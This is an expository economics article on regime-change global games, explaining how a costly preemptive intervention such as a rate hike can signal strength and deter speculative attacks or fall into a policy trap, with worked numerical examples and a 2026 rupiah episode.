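# Preemptive policy intervention as a signal in regime-change games: when it deters attacks and when it backfires

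## How a coordinated attack succeeds or fails

A preemptive policy intervention is a costly measure that an authority takes to discourage an attack before it begins. A central bank may raise interest rates before speculators sell its currency, and a government may put more police on the streets before a protest. Economists study such measures with regime-change games, which are models in which a regime, or status quo (such as a currency peg, a bank or a government), collapses if enough people act against it at once. The authority usually knows more than the crowd about how much pressure the regime can take, so the effect of the measure is hard to judge. A higher interest rate makes it more expensive to bet against the currency, but traders may also wonder what the central bank knows that made it act.

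In 2026, traders in the Indonesian rupiah had to work out what a series of interest rate rises meant. On 9 June, more than a week before its next scheduled meeting, Bank Indonesia raised its main rate by a quarter of a point to 5.5%. The rupiah had fallen past 18,000 to the dollar, a record low, and the bank had already surprised markets with a half-point rise in May, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Indonesia's central bank unveils surprise rate hike to stem rupiah rout*. The bank raised rates again the following week. Valenta (2026), in *Bank Indonesia raises rates for the second time in eight days*, reported that analysts took this as a sign of determination to act early, but a trader could just as well have taken it as a sign of alarm. In November the bank raised rates yet again, after a new all-time low that Central Banking's *BI tightens to stabilise rupiah and keep inflation in check*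 (2026) records. That doesn't show that the June rises backfired, since energy costs were also pulling the rupiah down and it might have fallen further without the rises. The rupiah floats, so there was no peg to break, but traders attacking a peg also have to work out what the central bank's move means.

### The game

The game has one policymaker and a very large number of agents, each too small to affect the outcome alone. Each agent either attacks or stays out. The size of the attack, A, is the share of agents who attack, so it runs from 0 to 1. The regime's strength, θ (theta), is the size of attack that it can withstand: a regime with θ = 0.3 falls once 30% of the agents attack. Play goes in this order:

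1. The policymaker learns θ and sets r, the cost of attacking. The lowest level, r0, is free. Anything higher costs her C(r).
2. Each agent sees r, has some information of her own about θ, and decides whether to attack at the same moment as everyone else.
3. The policymaker sees how many agents attacked, and either keeps the regime or gives it up.

The agents' payoffs are simple:

| | Regime falls | Regime survives |
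|---|---|---|
| Attack | 1 − r | −r |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

A currency trader attacks by borrowing the currency and selling it for dollars. She pays interest r on the loan whatever happens, and she gains 1 if the currency is devalued. If she puts the probability of a collapse at p, her expected payoff from attacking is p(1 − r) − (1 − p)r, which simplifies to p − r. So she attacks when p is greater than r.

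The policymaker gets θ − A if she holds on against an attack of size A, and 0 if she gives up. By the third stage she has already incurred the cost C(r) whatever she chooses, so she holds on exactly when θ is greater than A. Here θ is both the regime's strength and its value to the policymaker when nobody attacks. Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan's *Signaling in a Global Game* (2006) uses this set-up. The analysis would change little if the regime fell automatically whenever θ was not greater than A, as a bank does when it runs out of cash.

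The same game fits other cases. Angeletos and Pavan (2013), in *Selection-free predictions in global games with endogenous information and multiple equilibria*, mention a government that uses fiscal austerity to defend against creditors who may refuse to renew their loans, and a dictator who strengthens the militia for fear of a revolt.

### When everyone knows the regime's strength

Suppose first that θ is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If θ is zero or less, the policymaker gives up even when nobody attacks, so attacking is an agent's dominant choice (the best one whatever the others do). If θ is above 1, the regime survives even when everyone attacks, so staying out is dominant.

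When θ is between 0 and 1, there are two equilibria, or patterns of behaviour that no agent would want to depart from on her own. For example, if θ = 0.6, r = 0.5 and all the agents attack, the regime falls and each earns 0.5, more than the 0 she would get by staying out. If none attack, the regime stands, and an agent who attacked alone would lose 0.5. Whichever outcome the agents expect is the one that occurs. The same is true for every θ in this range, so the regime's strength within it does not affect which outcomes are possible.

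Obstfeld's *Rational and Self-Fulfilling Balance-of-Payments Crises* (a 1984 working paper, published in a journal in 1986) gave an early example of this kind of crisis. In the models economists then used, the government's credit policy made the peg's collapse inevitable, and the run determined only when it happened. Obstfeld modeled a peg that could last forever. If the central bank kept its credit policy unchanged after a run, the currency would gain value once the peg ended, so nobody would want to join the run. But if people expect the bank to switch to inflationary credit growth after a collapse, the currency can lose value, and each trader then has an incentive to join a run she expects others to start. The model has multiple equilibria because of this expected policy change, and it has no parameter for strength. Obstfeld's *The Logic of Currency Crises*, a decade later, is closer to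 the game above because its government pursues its own goals and responds to the markets.

A model with two equilibria, in which either outcome can happen, does not explain why a crisis occurs when it does. Morris and Shin (1998), in *Unique Equilibrium in a Model of Self-Fulfilling Currency Attacks*, observed that by most accounts the European Exchange Rate Mechanism had been "ripe" for attack for at least two years before it broke down in the early 1990s, and the Mexican peso for perhaps a year before it was attacked.

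The model also cannot be used to predict whether raising the cost of attacking makes an attack less likely. If the cost rises from 0.5 to 0.9 in the example above, agents who all attack together still earn 0.1 each, and an agent who attacks alone still loses, so both equilibria remain.

### How private signals remove the multiplicity

Morris and Shin avoided this problem by dropping the assumption of common knowledge. They built on *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993), which introduced the global game, in which players do not know the exact payoffs and each observes them with a small error of her own. For two players with two actions each, Carlsson and van Damme proved that as the errors shrink towards zero, only the "risk-dominant" outcome survives. In a symmetric game, this means that each player takes the action that would be best if the other player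 were equally likely to take either action.

In the regime-change game, each agent receives a private signal x, which is θ plus an error. Let the error be equally likely to fall anywhere between −σ and σ, independently for each agent, and let the agents have no other information about θ. An agent with signal x then thinks that θ is equally likely to be anywhere from x − σ to x + σ.

The argument now proceeds by elimination. With r = 0.5 and σ = 0.1, an agent with a signal below 0 thinks θ is more likely than not to be negative, in which case the regime falls by itself. Her chance of success is above 0.5, so she attacks regardless of what she expects from the others. The other agents can infer that everyone with a signal below 0 will attack. When θ is slightly above 0, a share (0.1 − θ)/0.2 of agents still has signals below 0, and their attack alone brings down any regime with θ up to 0.083.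 An agent with a signal below 0.083 therefore thinks a collapse more likely than not, and she attacks too. Repeating this reasoning raises the cutoff to 0.153, then to 0.211.

The same reasoning also works from the top down. Agents with signals above 1 stay out for certain, then those above 0.917, then those above 0.847. Each round closes a sixth of the remaining distance to 0.5, from both sides. In the end, the only strategy left is to attack if the signal is below 0.5 and stay out if it is above.

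Getting within 0.01 of the answer takes 22 rounds of reasoning. With more precise signals, at σ = 0.01, it takes 198, and no trader reasons like that. *Global Games* (Morris and Shin, 2000) provides a simpler rule of thumb. An agent whose signal is exactly at the cutoff doesn't know how it ranks among everyone else's signals, so to her the share of agents who attack is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Agents can therefore estimate θ from their signals, treat every size of attack as equally likely, and choose the better action. When the noise is small, agents who follow this rule make practically the same choices as agents who reason through every round.

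A tiny error makes such a difference because it limits what agents know about each other's knowledge, even at σ = 0.01, when everyone knows θ almost exactly. Suppose an agent's signal is 0.5 and σ is 0.1. She knows that θ is positive, because her signal is off by at most 0.1. Others' signals can differ from hers by up to 0.2, so she knows that they know it too. She even knows that they know that everyone knows it. To go one level further, she would need a signal of 0.7. A smaller σ adds more levels, but their number is always finite, so it is never common knowledge that the regime could survive if left alone.

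Heinemann and Illing (2000), in *Speculative Attacks*, extended the uniqueness result to a broader class of error distributions, but public information can undermine it. In a related game in which agents decide whether to invest, Morris and Shin add a public signal that everyone sees, and the equilibrium remains unique only if private signals are precise enough relative to the public one. When the standard deviation of the public information is 0.1, private errors must have a standard deviation below about 0.034. Above that, multiple equilibria return for some values of the public signal.

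### The two thresholds

Iterated elimination leaves a pair of thresholds. Agents attack if their signal is below x0, and the regime falls if its strength is below θ0. When the cost of attacking is r0, two conditions determine both thresholds.

First, a regime of strength θ0 is on the edge, so the attack on it is exactly as large as it can withstand. The share of agents with signals below x0 when the true strength is θ0 is (x0 − θ0 + σ)/2σ, and so

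(x0 − θ0 + σ)/2σ = θ0.

The agent with signal x0 is on the edge too: she is indifferent between attacking and staying out, which means that she puts the chance of a collapse at exactly r0. Since she thinks θ equally likely to be anywhere from x0 − σ to x0 + σ,

(θ0 − x0 + σ)/2σ = r0.

Add the two equations. On the left everything cancels except 2σ/2σ, which is 1, so θ0 + r0 = 1. Putting this back into the second equation gives the other threshold:

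θ0 = 1 − r0

x0 = 1 − r0 + σ(1 − 2r0)

Lukyanov (2025), in *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game*, finds the same pair of thresholds for the same error distribution. The first threshold depends neither on σ nor on the errors being uniform. It follows from the rule of thumb. If every size of attack is equally likely, an attack is large enough to topple a regime of strength θ with probability 1 − θ, and the agent is indifferent when that probability equals r0.

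Morris and Shin's 1998 paper gives a different, incorrect formula for the case of very small errors. They had assumed that a speculator who is indifferent between attacking and not attacking thinks the peg equally likely to fall or to hold. In *Global Games* they credit Heinemann with finding the mistake and correct the probability of a fall to 1 minus the share of speculators needed to break the peg. In the game here that share is θ, so the corrected condition is again 1 − θ0 = r0.

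### A running example

All the later calculations use the same numbers. The baseline cost of attacking is r0 = 0.5, and the policymaker can raise it to any r below 1 at a cost of C(r) = r − 0.5. Without intervention, the regime falls when θ is below θ0 = 0.5. The signal cutoff x0 is also 0.5, regardless of how precise the signals are, because 1 − 2r0 is zero.

The size of the attack does depend on the noise. Here it is for five regimes, with the policymaker's payoff:

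| Strength θ | Attack, σ = 0.1 | Payoff | Attack, σ = 0.4 | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 0 (falls) | 75% | 0 (falls) |
| 0.45 | 75% | 0 (falls) | 56% | 0 (falls) |
| 0.55 | 25% | 0.30 | 44% | 0.11 |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0.70 | 25% | 0.45 |
| 0.90 | 0% | 0.90 | 0% | 0.90 |

The same regimes survive in both cases, but when signals are noisy, some fairly strong regimes have to fight off an attack first. At θ = 0.7 and σ = 0.4, a quarter of the agents misjudge the regime badly enough to attack it, and the policymaker loses 0.25 repelling them.

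### Why a higher cost seems always to help

Since θ0 = 1 − r0, every increase in the cost of attacking lowers the threshold by the same amount. A policymaker who raises r to 0.7, which costs 0.2, would therefore seem to lower the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 and save every regime in between. For example, when σ is 0.1 and attacking has its baseline cost, every agent attacks a regime with θ = 0.4, and it falls. Raising r to 0.7 lowers the signal cutoff to 0.26, and nobody attacks because no agent has a signal that low. The policymaker ends up with 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 instead of nothing. Morris and Shin concluded more generally in 1998 that higher transaction costs prevent currency crises, and they applied this to the then-popular proposal to throw sand into the wheels of international finance.

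The inference assumes that agents learn nothing about θ from the policy. In the calculation above, an agent with a signal of 0.35 believes that θ is between 0.25 and 0.45 whether the cost is 0.5 or 0.7. This assumption is reasonable if the cost rose for reasons unrelated to the regime's strength, for instance because parliament passed a tax on currency trades years earlier. It also holds, as Lukyanov notes, if agents are naive and look only at what an attack would cost them.

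The formula θ0 = 1 − r accounts for how r changes the cost of attacking, but not for how it changes agents' beliefs about θ. Ignoring beliefs is not reasonable when a central bank knows θ and chooses r with a possible attack in mind. For example, when σ = 0.1, a central bank with θ = 0.9 faces no attack at the baseline cost, so it has no reason to spend 0.2 on preventing one. Agents who see the cost rise to 0.7 can therefore rule out θ = 0.9.

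## How a costly intervention can deter an attack

Agents who see the cost of attacking rise to 0.7 can rule out the weakest regimes as well as the strongest. A policymaker with θ = 0.1 gains at most 0.1 by keeping her regime, and the measure costs 0.2, so she would rather let the regime fall. A policymaker who intervenes must have a regime worth at least 0.2 to her. She must also expect at least 20% of agents to attack if she does nothing, because a smaller attack would cost her less than the measure.

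Angeletos and colleagues show that these inferences can support an equilibrium in which intervention deters attacks. In this active-policy equilibrium, policymakers of intermediate strength, from θL to θH, raise the cost of attacking from r0 to r1, and agents then do not attack. Weaker and stronger policymakers do not intervene. Agents who see no intervention attack if their signals are below a cutoff, xN. The game also has an inactive-policy equilibrium, in which agents would ignore an intervention, so no policymaker intervenes.

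In the running example, with σ = 0.1 and r1 = 0.7, the active-policy equilibrium looks like this:

- The policymaker raises the cost of attacking to 0.7 if θ is between 0.2 and 0.32, and otherwise leaves it at 0.5.
- Agents who see a cost of 0.7 or more stay out. (An agent with a signal below −0.1 would still attack, since she knows that θ is negative, but nobody gets such a signal when θ is 0.2 or more.)
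- Agents who see a cost below 0.7 attack if their signals are below 0.26.

### Who pays for the measure

Suppose the policymaker does nothing, so that agents with signals below 0.26 attack. Signals lie within 0.1 of θ, so for θ between 0.16 and 0.36 the size of the attack is

A = (0.36 − θ)/0.2.

Below 0.16 everyone attacks, and above 0.36 nobody does. If the policymaker pays 0.2 instead, nobody attacks and she ends up with θ − 0.2. Here are both options for seven regimes:

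| Strength θ | Attack if she does nothing | Payoff if she does nothing | Payoff if she pays | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 100% | 0 (falls) | −0.10 | Nothing |
| 0.20 | 80% | 0 (falls) | 0 | Indifferent |
| 0.25 | 55% | 0 (falls) | 0.05 | Pays |
| 0.31 | 25% | 0.06 | 0.11 | Pays |
| 0.32 | 20% | 0.12 | 0.12 | Indifferent |
| 0.34 | 10% | 0.24 | 0.14 | Nothing |
| 0.40 | 0% | 0.40 | 0.20 | Nothing |

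If the policymaker with θ = 0.1 took the measure, agents would stay out and her regime would survive, but the measure would cost her 0.2 and the regime is worth only 0.1. At θ = 0.34, the regime is well worth keeping, but few agents attack, and withstanding them costs the policymaker 0.1, half the cost of deterring them.

In Angeletos and colleagues' model, the policymaker intervenes if the cost is no greater than either θ or the size of the attack she would otherwise face. When θ is between 0.2 and 0.3, she intervenes to save the regime, which would otherwise fall. When θ is between 0.3 and 0.32, the regime would survive anyway, and she intervenes only because doing so costs less than withstanding the attack.

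She also has no reason to choose any level other than 0.5 or 0.7. Going above 0.7 costs more and can't reduce the attack, which is already zero at 0.7. Going up to 0.6 costs 0.1 and doesn't reduce the attack either, because agents who see 0.6 use the same cutoff as agents who see 0.5.

Agents attack just as readily at a cost of 0.6 because of their guesses about who would choose it. No policymaker chooses 0.6 in this equilibrium, so an agent who sees it has to guess. An agent with a signal of 0.2 might guess that θ is 0.25. That regime falls if everyone with a signal below 0.26 attacks, so she attacks too, despite the higher cost. Angeletos and colleagues restrict these guesses with the "intuitive criterion", a rule proposed by the game theorists Cho and Kreps. Under this rule, agents can't attribute a surprise move to a policymaker who would lose by making it however agents responded. Choosing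 0.6 costs the policymaker 0.1, so one with θ = 0.05 would lose by choosing it, and agents can't attribute the move to her. One with θ = 0.25 gets 0.05 in equilibrium and would get 0.15 if choosing 0.6 prevented the attack, so the rule allows the agent's guess.

### What agents learn when they see the measure

In the no-signalling benchmark, where the cost of attacking is fixed at r0, the reasoning that leads to an attack starts from agents with signals below 0, who think the regime will probably fall by itself. An intervention removes this starting point, because everyone sees it and so knows that θ is at least 0.2, knows that everyone else knows it, and so on. Private signals alone never produce such common knowledge, however precise they are. Lukyanov describes this as removing the lower dominance region, the range of very weak regimes that agents would attack whatever they expected others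 to do. Once no agent is bound to attack, it is consistent for all of them to stay out, because an agent who expects the others to stay out would incur a cost of 0.7 for an attack that is certain to fail.

The agents stay out because each expects the others to stay out, not because they have learned that the regime is strong. The public intervention lets them coordinate on this. They know that θ is at most 0.32, so an attack by a third of them would bring the regime down, and each would earn 0.3 if they all attacked.

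This is why the measure would not work against a single trader with the resources of the whole crowd. Angeletos and colleagues point out that such a trader could topple any regime with θ below 1 without help. A trader with a signal below 0.9 would be sure of winning, and would attack as readily at a cost of 0.7 as at 0.5. When signals are very precise, nearly every regime with θ below 1 would therefore fall.

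### What agents learn when they don't see it

Agents also learn something when the policymaker does not intervene. Policymakers with θ between 0.2 and 0.32 always intervene, so an agent who sees no intervention knows that θ is either below 0.2, in which case the regime will fall, or above 0.32, in which case it will survive. Her private signal helps her judge which.

Take an agent with a signal of 0.24. Before looking at the policy, she thinks θ is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34. Seeing no intervention, she removes the stretch from 0.2 to 0.32. What remains is 0.14 to 0.2, which has a length of 0.06, and 0.32 to 0.34, which has a length of 0.02. She therefore puts the chance of a collapse at 0.06/0.08, or 75%, and attacks. The same calculation for other signals gives:

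| Signal | Chance of collapse, given no intervention |
|---|---|
| 0.22 or lower | 100% |
| 0.24 | 75% |
| 0.26 | 50% |
| 0.28 | 25% |
| 0.30 or higher | 0% |

Attacking costs 0.5, so an agent attacks only if she believes the chance of collapse is above 50%. This confirms that the cutoff is 0.26. Agents also learn from a policymaker's inaction. An agent with a signal of 0.3 can't tell from the signal alone whether θ is 0.21 or 0.39, but when she sees no intervention, she knows that θ is at least 0.32 and that an attack will fail.

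### Solving for the thresholds

Three unknowns describe the equilibrium: θL, θH and xN. Each comes with a condition that somebody is indifferent.

The weakest policymaker who pays is indifferent between paying and letting the regime fall. If she pays, nobody attacks and she gets θL − C(r1). If she doesn't, she gets 0. So

θL = C(r1).

The strongest policymaker who pays is indifferent between paying and fighting off the attack. The attack that θH would face is the share of agents with signals below xN, so

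(xN + σ − θH)/2σ = C(r1).

The marginal agent, whose signal is exactly xN, is indifferent between attacking and staying out when she sees no intervention. She must therefore put the chance of a collapse at r0. Her signal alone tells her that θ is in a window from xN − σ to xN + σ, which has a length of 2σ. The absence of an intervention removes the middle of the window, from θL to θH, and a collapse happens only in the part below θL. So

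(θL − xN + σ)/(2σ − (θH − θL)) = r0.

The quickest way to solve these is to work out the length of each part of the window. The part above θH runs up to xN + σ. By the condition for the strongest policymaker who pays, with C(r1) replaced by θL, its length is 2σθL. For the chance of a collapse to be r0, the part below θL must be r0/(1 − r0) times as long, which makes it 2σθLr0/(1 − r0). Together, the two parts have a length of 2σθL/(1 − r0). The removed part in the middle is what remains of 2σ, and this gives

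θH = θL + 2σ(1 − θL/(1 − r0)).

The marginal agent's signal lies σ above the bottom of her window, and the bottom is 2σθLr0/(1 − r0) below θL, so

xN = σ + θL(1 − 2σr0/(1 − r0)).

In the example, the measure costs 0.2, so θL = 0.2. Then θH = 0.2 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.32, and xN = 0.1 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.26.

The marginal agent's signal of 0.26 puts θ between 0.16 and 0.36. Excluding 0.2 to 0.32 leaves 0.16 to 0.2, where the regime falls, and 0.32 to 0.36, where it survives. Both intervals are 0.04 long, so she puts the chance of collapse at one half, which equals the cost of attacking.

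If the errors are not uniform, the same three conditions apply and only the formula for the share of agents below a cutoff changes. The shape of the cost function matters more. Lukyanov obtains these thresholds for uniform errors but assumes that the cost of the measure is half the square of the increase in r. Raising r from 0.5 to 0.7 would then cost only 0.02 instead of 0.2, and every regime at 0.02 or above would survive.

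The derivation would also hold if agents expected a level other than r1 = 0.7, as long as its cost was at most θ0 = 1 − r0, which is 0.5 in the example. A policymaker would use a measure that costs 0.55 only if her regime was worth at least 0.55 to her. But a regime of that strength faces an attack of just 25% in the no-signalling benchmark, so she would be better off doing nothing.

### Regimes that survive without paying

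In the active-policy equilibrium, the regime falls only if θ is below 0.2, compared with 0.5 in the benchmark. Of the additional regimes that survive, only those with θ between 0.2 and 0.32 intervene. The rest, with θ up to 0.5, survive without intervening, and those above 0.36 are not even attacked.

In the benchmark, a regime with θ = 0.45, for example, falls to an attack by 75% of agents. When the policymaker has the option to intervene, the same regime faces no attack and she pays nothing. Angeletos and Pavan argue that if a weaker policymaker can save her regime with some measure, a stronger one can imitate her. The policymaker with θ = 0.45 could pay 0.2, face no attack and keep 0.25, so she will never accept an outcome in which the regime falls and she gets 0. Agents with signals near 0.45 can work out that an attack would fail, so they don't attack and she doesn't need to pay.

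It is less obvious why the paying should stop at 0.32. Perhaps, if agents expected policymakers at 0.4 or 0.5 to pay too, inaction at those strengths would look bad enough to force them to. Angeletos and Pavan rule this out for a broad class of payoffs, by a round-by-round elimination like the one used for the benchmark, but applied to the policymaker's choices as well as the agents'. With the numbers of the example, it goes like this:

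1. Every regime above 0.2 survives, since its policymaker could pay. An agent with a signal of 0.3 or more knows that θ is at least 0.2, so she stays out.
2. If only agents with signals below 0.3 attack, a regime with θ = 0.36 faces an attack of 20% at most, and stronger regimes face less. No policymaker above 0.36 will pay 0.2 to avoid that.
3. Agents now know that nobody above 0.36 pays. An agent with a signal above 0.28 who sees no intervention must then allow for enough surviving regimes that attacking is no longer worth it.
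4. With the cutoff at 0.28 or lower, nobody above 0.34 will pay.

The next rounds lower the upper limit to 0.33 and then 0.325, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.32. So in any equilibrium where policymakers who intervene choose r1 = 0.7, none of them is above 0.32, whatever agents initially expected.

### Raising the cost and revealing information

To separate the effect of the higher cost of attacking from the effect on agents' beliefs, suppose the policymaker cannot change that cost but can publicly throw away 0.2. Economists call this money burning, which is costly for the policymaker but does not affect agents' payoffs.

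The conditions for θL, θH and xN contain r0, but they depend on r1 only through the cost of the measure, C(r1). The marginal agent sees no intervention, so her cost of attacking is r0. Agents who see the measure stay out, so nobody incurs the higher cost of 0.7. Burning 0.2 would therefore leave θL, θH and xN at 0.2, 0.32 and 0.26, provided agents respond to it in the same way. Agents need to learn only that the regime is worth at least 0.2 to the policymaker, and burning the money shows this because no policymaker with a less valuable regime would do it.

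| | Cost of attacking | Regime survives from |
|---|---|---|
| No measure | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A law raises the cost for every regime alike | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| The policymaker burns 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| The policymaker pays 0.2 to raise the cost | 0.7 | 0.2 |

The second row has only the direct effect, since agents learn nothing about θ from such a law. The third row has only the informational effect, which is larger here. The last row has both, but the direct effect does not change the outcome.

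Angeletos and colleagues conclude from their money-burning case that the signalling role of policy matters more than its direct effect on payoffs. This is true of which equilibria exist, but the direct effect could still matter in practice. If the intervention raises the cost of attacking to 0.7, an agent attacks only if she thinks a collapse is more than 70% likely. If the policymaker only burns money, the cost stays at 0.5 and she attacks if she thinks a collapse is more than 50% likely. Raising the cost can therefore deter agents who are unsure how the others will respond, even when burning money would not.

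*Defense Feedback and Global-Game Selection* (Lukyanov and Yosifov, 2026) studies a defence that affects payoffs but reveals nothing, the opposite of money burning. In the model, a large investor who wants a currency peg to survive can buy the currency, at a cost, to offset part of the attack. The investor has only a noisy signal of the peg's strength and acts at the same time as the small traders, who don't see what the investor does.

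The investor also buys only when the peg is of intermediate strength, because a very weak peg would fall despite the purchases and a strong one would survive without them. So a defence limited to intermediate regimes can arise without any signalling.

The hidden defence can also make the outcome depend on expectations. If traders attack only on very low signals, the investor's fixed capacity determines whether a wider range of pegs survives. The investor is then more willing to step in, which justifies the traders' caution. In a constructed numerical example, not fitted to any real market, Lukyanov and Yosifov prove that there are exactly three equilibria in which all traders use the same cutoff. The investor is active in two of them and never acts in the third. Several equilibria can therefore arise without an observed measure, although in the game where the policymaker moves first, information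 alone is enough to produce them.

### Why no attack follows an intervention

In the active-policy equilibrium that Angeletos and colleagues construct, no agent attacks after seeing the measure. Angeletos and Pavan prove that this holds in every equilibrium in which some policymakers intervene, and that all those who intervene choose the same level.

The proof relies on the policymaker's ability to predict whether the regime will fall. She knows θ and, in equilibrium, the agents' strategy. Because there are very many agents and their errors are independent, she can calculate exactly how many will attack at each level of r. If she predicted that the regime would fall even after she intervened, she would do nothing and avoid the cost. So every policymaker who intervenes knows that her regime will survive.

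Agents can follow the same reasoning. When they see a measure that some policymakers take in equilibrium, they know that the regime will survive and that they would lose r by attacking. This is true for any private signal, so none of them attacks.

All the policymakers who intervene therefore choose the same level. If some chose 0.7 and others 0.8, neither group would face an attack, and those at 0.8 could save 0.1 by switching to 0.7. But the common level can differ between equilibria.

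The result also holds when the policymaker doesn't control whether the regime survives. It assumes that once the regime has fallen, the policymaker no longer cares how large the attack was. Angeletos and Pavan think this assumption is natural for a dictator, who might well be dead by then, and for a central bank that gives up the peg instead of spending its reserves to defend it.

In the equilibrium Lukyanov solves, the attack after an intervention is always zero, so intervening can't backfire by provoking a larger attack. He suggests this may happen when citizens see a heavy police presence as a sign of fear, but the equilibrium doesn't include that effect. The policymaker may still regret the cost of intervening.

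Central banks sometimes raise interest rates and lose the peg anyway. The model can't produce this, because its policymaker is never surprised. Angeletos and Pavan acknowledge that the result depends on there being no further uncertainty about the attack once the policy is in place, such as from bad economic news or a shift in the mood of some irrational traders. They show that modest shocks of this kind change the result little. Suppose that any regime may collapse by accident, with a small probability that doesn't depend on the policy. Agents who see the intervention then expect a collapse with that small probability instead of zero, which is still too low to justify an attack that costs 0.7. The policymaker's thresholds shift a little, and some interventions now end in collapse, though not because agents attacked. If accidents were likely enough, agents would attack whatever the policymaker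 did.

The result also depends on agents seeing the policy clearly. Angeletos and colleagues consider a version in which each agent observes r with an error that can be arbitrarily large, so a high reading never proves that the policymaker has intervened. Agents with low enough private signals then attack whatever reading of r they get, so every intervention meets at least a small attack. In some equilibria, policymakers of intermediate strength still intervene, and they face a smaller attack than if they had done nothing.

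## Why agents can disregard the same intervention

In the active-policy equilibrium, raising the cost of attacking to 0.7 stops the attack because each agent expects it to stop the others. With the same costs, signals and policymaker, there is also an equilibrium in which each agent expects the others to attack anyway, and the increase has no effect.

### The inactive-policy equilibrium

Suppose that, in the running example with σ = 0.1, every agent attacks if her signal is below 0.5, whatever cost of attacking she sees. The size of the attack then depends only on θ. Raising the cost would not shrink the attack, and the policymaker would have to pay for the measure, so no policymaker raises it. Since policymakers of every strength leave the cost at 0.5, an agent who sees 0.5 learns nothing about θ. Her best cutoff is therefore 0.5, as in the no-signalling benchmark, and the regime falls when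 θ is below 0.5.

Attacking must also remain worthwhile for agents if a policymaker raises the cost of attacking anyway. Suppose a policymaker with θ = 0.45 raised it to 0.9, at a cost to her of 0.4. Signals would lie between 0.35 and 0.55, so 75% of agents would have signals below 0.5. If they all attacked, the regime would fall and each of them would earn 0.1, so an agent who expects this does better by attacking too.

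Agents can't ignore the rise completely, though. For the cutoff to stay at 0.5, an agent with a signal of exactly 0.5 must be indifferent between attacking and staying out. Her signal alone makes her think a collapse is 50% likely, but when attacking costs 0.7, she is indifferent only if she thinks it is 70% likely. The rise must therefore make her that much more pessimistic about the regime. *Coordination and Policy Traps* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2003) describes speculators in this case as behaving as if they ignored the central bank. If the policymaker only burned money, the cost of attacking would stay at 0.5 and agents could ignore the intervention completely.

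### The policy trap

The game also has many active-policy equilibria. Agents may stop attacking at any level r1 above 0.5, as long as the measure costs the policymaker no more than 0.5, and each such level has its own equilibrium. With σ = 0.1:

| Agents stop attacking at | Regime falls if θ is below | Policymakers who intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.21 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 to 0.26 |
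| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 to 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 to 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 to 0.44 |
| Never (inactive policy) | 0.5 | Nobody |

As r1 moves from 0.5 towards 1, the collapse threshold moves from 0 towards 0.5, its level in the inactive-policy equilibrium.

A policymaker with θ = 0.25 has a regime worth 0.25 to her. If agents stop attacking once the policy reaches 0.6, she keeps the regime at a cost of 0.1. If they stop at 0.7, keeping it costs her 0.2. If they stop only at 0.8, deterring them would cost 0.3, which is more than the regime is worth, so she lets it fall. If they never stop, no intervention would help her. The regime's strength and the agents' private signals are the same in all four cases, which differ only in what agents expect of each other and of her.

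Angeletos and colleagues call this situation a policy trap. The policymaker is free to choose r, but agents' expectations determine which levels of r work, and she can do no better than conform to them. In the inactive-policy equilibrium, she does not intervene because she knows that no intervention would work, so agents never see one that might change their minds. The trap matters for regimes with θ between 0 and 0.5, since weaker regimes fall and stronger ones survive in every equilibrium.

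### Interventions that agents did not expect

The policymaker in the model knows how high the cost of attacking must be to deter agents, so she never raises it too little by mistake. But suppose that agents stop attacking only when the cost reaches 0.7, and a policymaker with θ = 0.31 raises it to 0.6. The increase lowers her payoff by 0.1, and 25% of agents still attack, as many as if she had done nothing. Her payoff is 0.31 − 0.25 − 0.1 = −0.04, compared with 0.06 if she had done nothing and 0.11 if she had raised the cost to 0.7.

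In other equilibria with the same policies and outcomes, agents would respond to a surprise by attacking more. Angeletos and colleagues describe a version of the inactive-policy equilibrium in which, after any unexpected rise in the cost, each agent attacks unless her signal is so high that she knows the regime can withstand an attack by everyone. In the running example, agents with signals below 1.1 would attack. A regime with θ = 0.9 faces no attack if the policymaker leaves the cost alone. If she raised it to 0.7, every agent would attack and the regime would fall.

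Most agents can respond to the rise by attacking without changing their beliefs about θ. An agent with a signal of 0.8 already knows that θ is at most 0.9, so she knows the regime would fall if everyone attacked. She only has to take the surprise as a cue that everyone will. In the matching version of the active-policy equilibrium, agents respond this way to every level except 0.5 and the one they expect, so if they expected 0.7, even a rise to 0.8 would bring on a full attack. These attacks never happen, because the prospect of them keeps policymakers from making the surprise move.

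An intervention can fail if the policymaker doesn't know how far she must raise the cost of attacking to deter agents. In Angeletos and colleagues' 2003 paper, the level at which agents stop attacking is random, and known to them but not to the policymaker. Suppose it is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.8. Raising the cost to 0.6 costs her 0.1 and works half the time, so it is worth doing only if θ is at least 0.2. When signals are precise, policymakers with θ just above 0.2 intervene at this level, and half of them still lose the regime. The same measure, taken by equally strong regimes, would therefore look like a show of strength in some cases and panic in others.

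### What agents may believe after a surprise

How agents react to a surprise depends on what they believe when they see it. When they see a move that some policymakers make in equilibrium, they can update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence. The rule can't be applied to a move that no policymaker makes, called a move "off the equilibrium path", because that would mean dividing by zero. The basic definition of equilibrium allows agents to believe almost anything after such a move. In this game, the only restriction is that beliefs must fit the agent's private signal.

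This freedom can support some strange equilibria. Kreps and Sobel (1994) explain in their handbook survey, *Signalling*, that the party receiving a signal can threaten "with beliefs", by assuming the worst about anyone who makes an unexpected move. In one of their examples, a used-car seller knows whether her car is good or a lemon and can offer a warranty. There may be an equilibrium in which no seller offers one because buyers would take it as proof of a lemon, even though a warranty on a lemon would cost the seller more in repairs.

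The intuitive criterion, from Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987), rules out some of these beliefs, because receivers can't attribute a surprise move to a sender who was certain to lose by making it. If a four-month warranty would cost the owner of a lemon more than the best possible price could cover, a buyer who sees one must conclude that the car is good. Owners of good cars will then offer the warranty, so the equilibrium without warranties fails the criterion.

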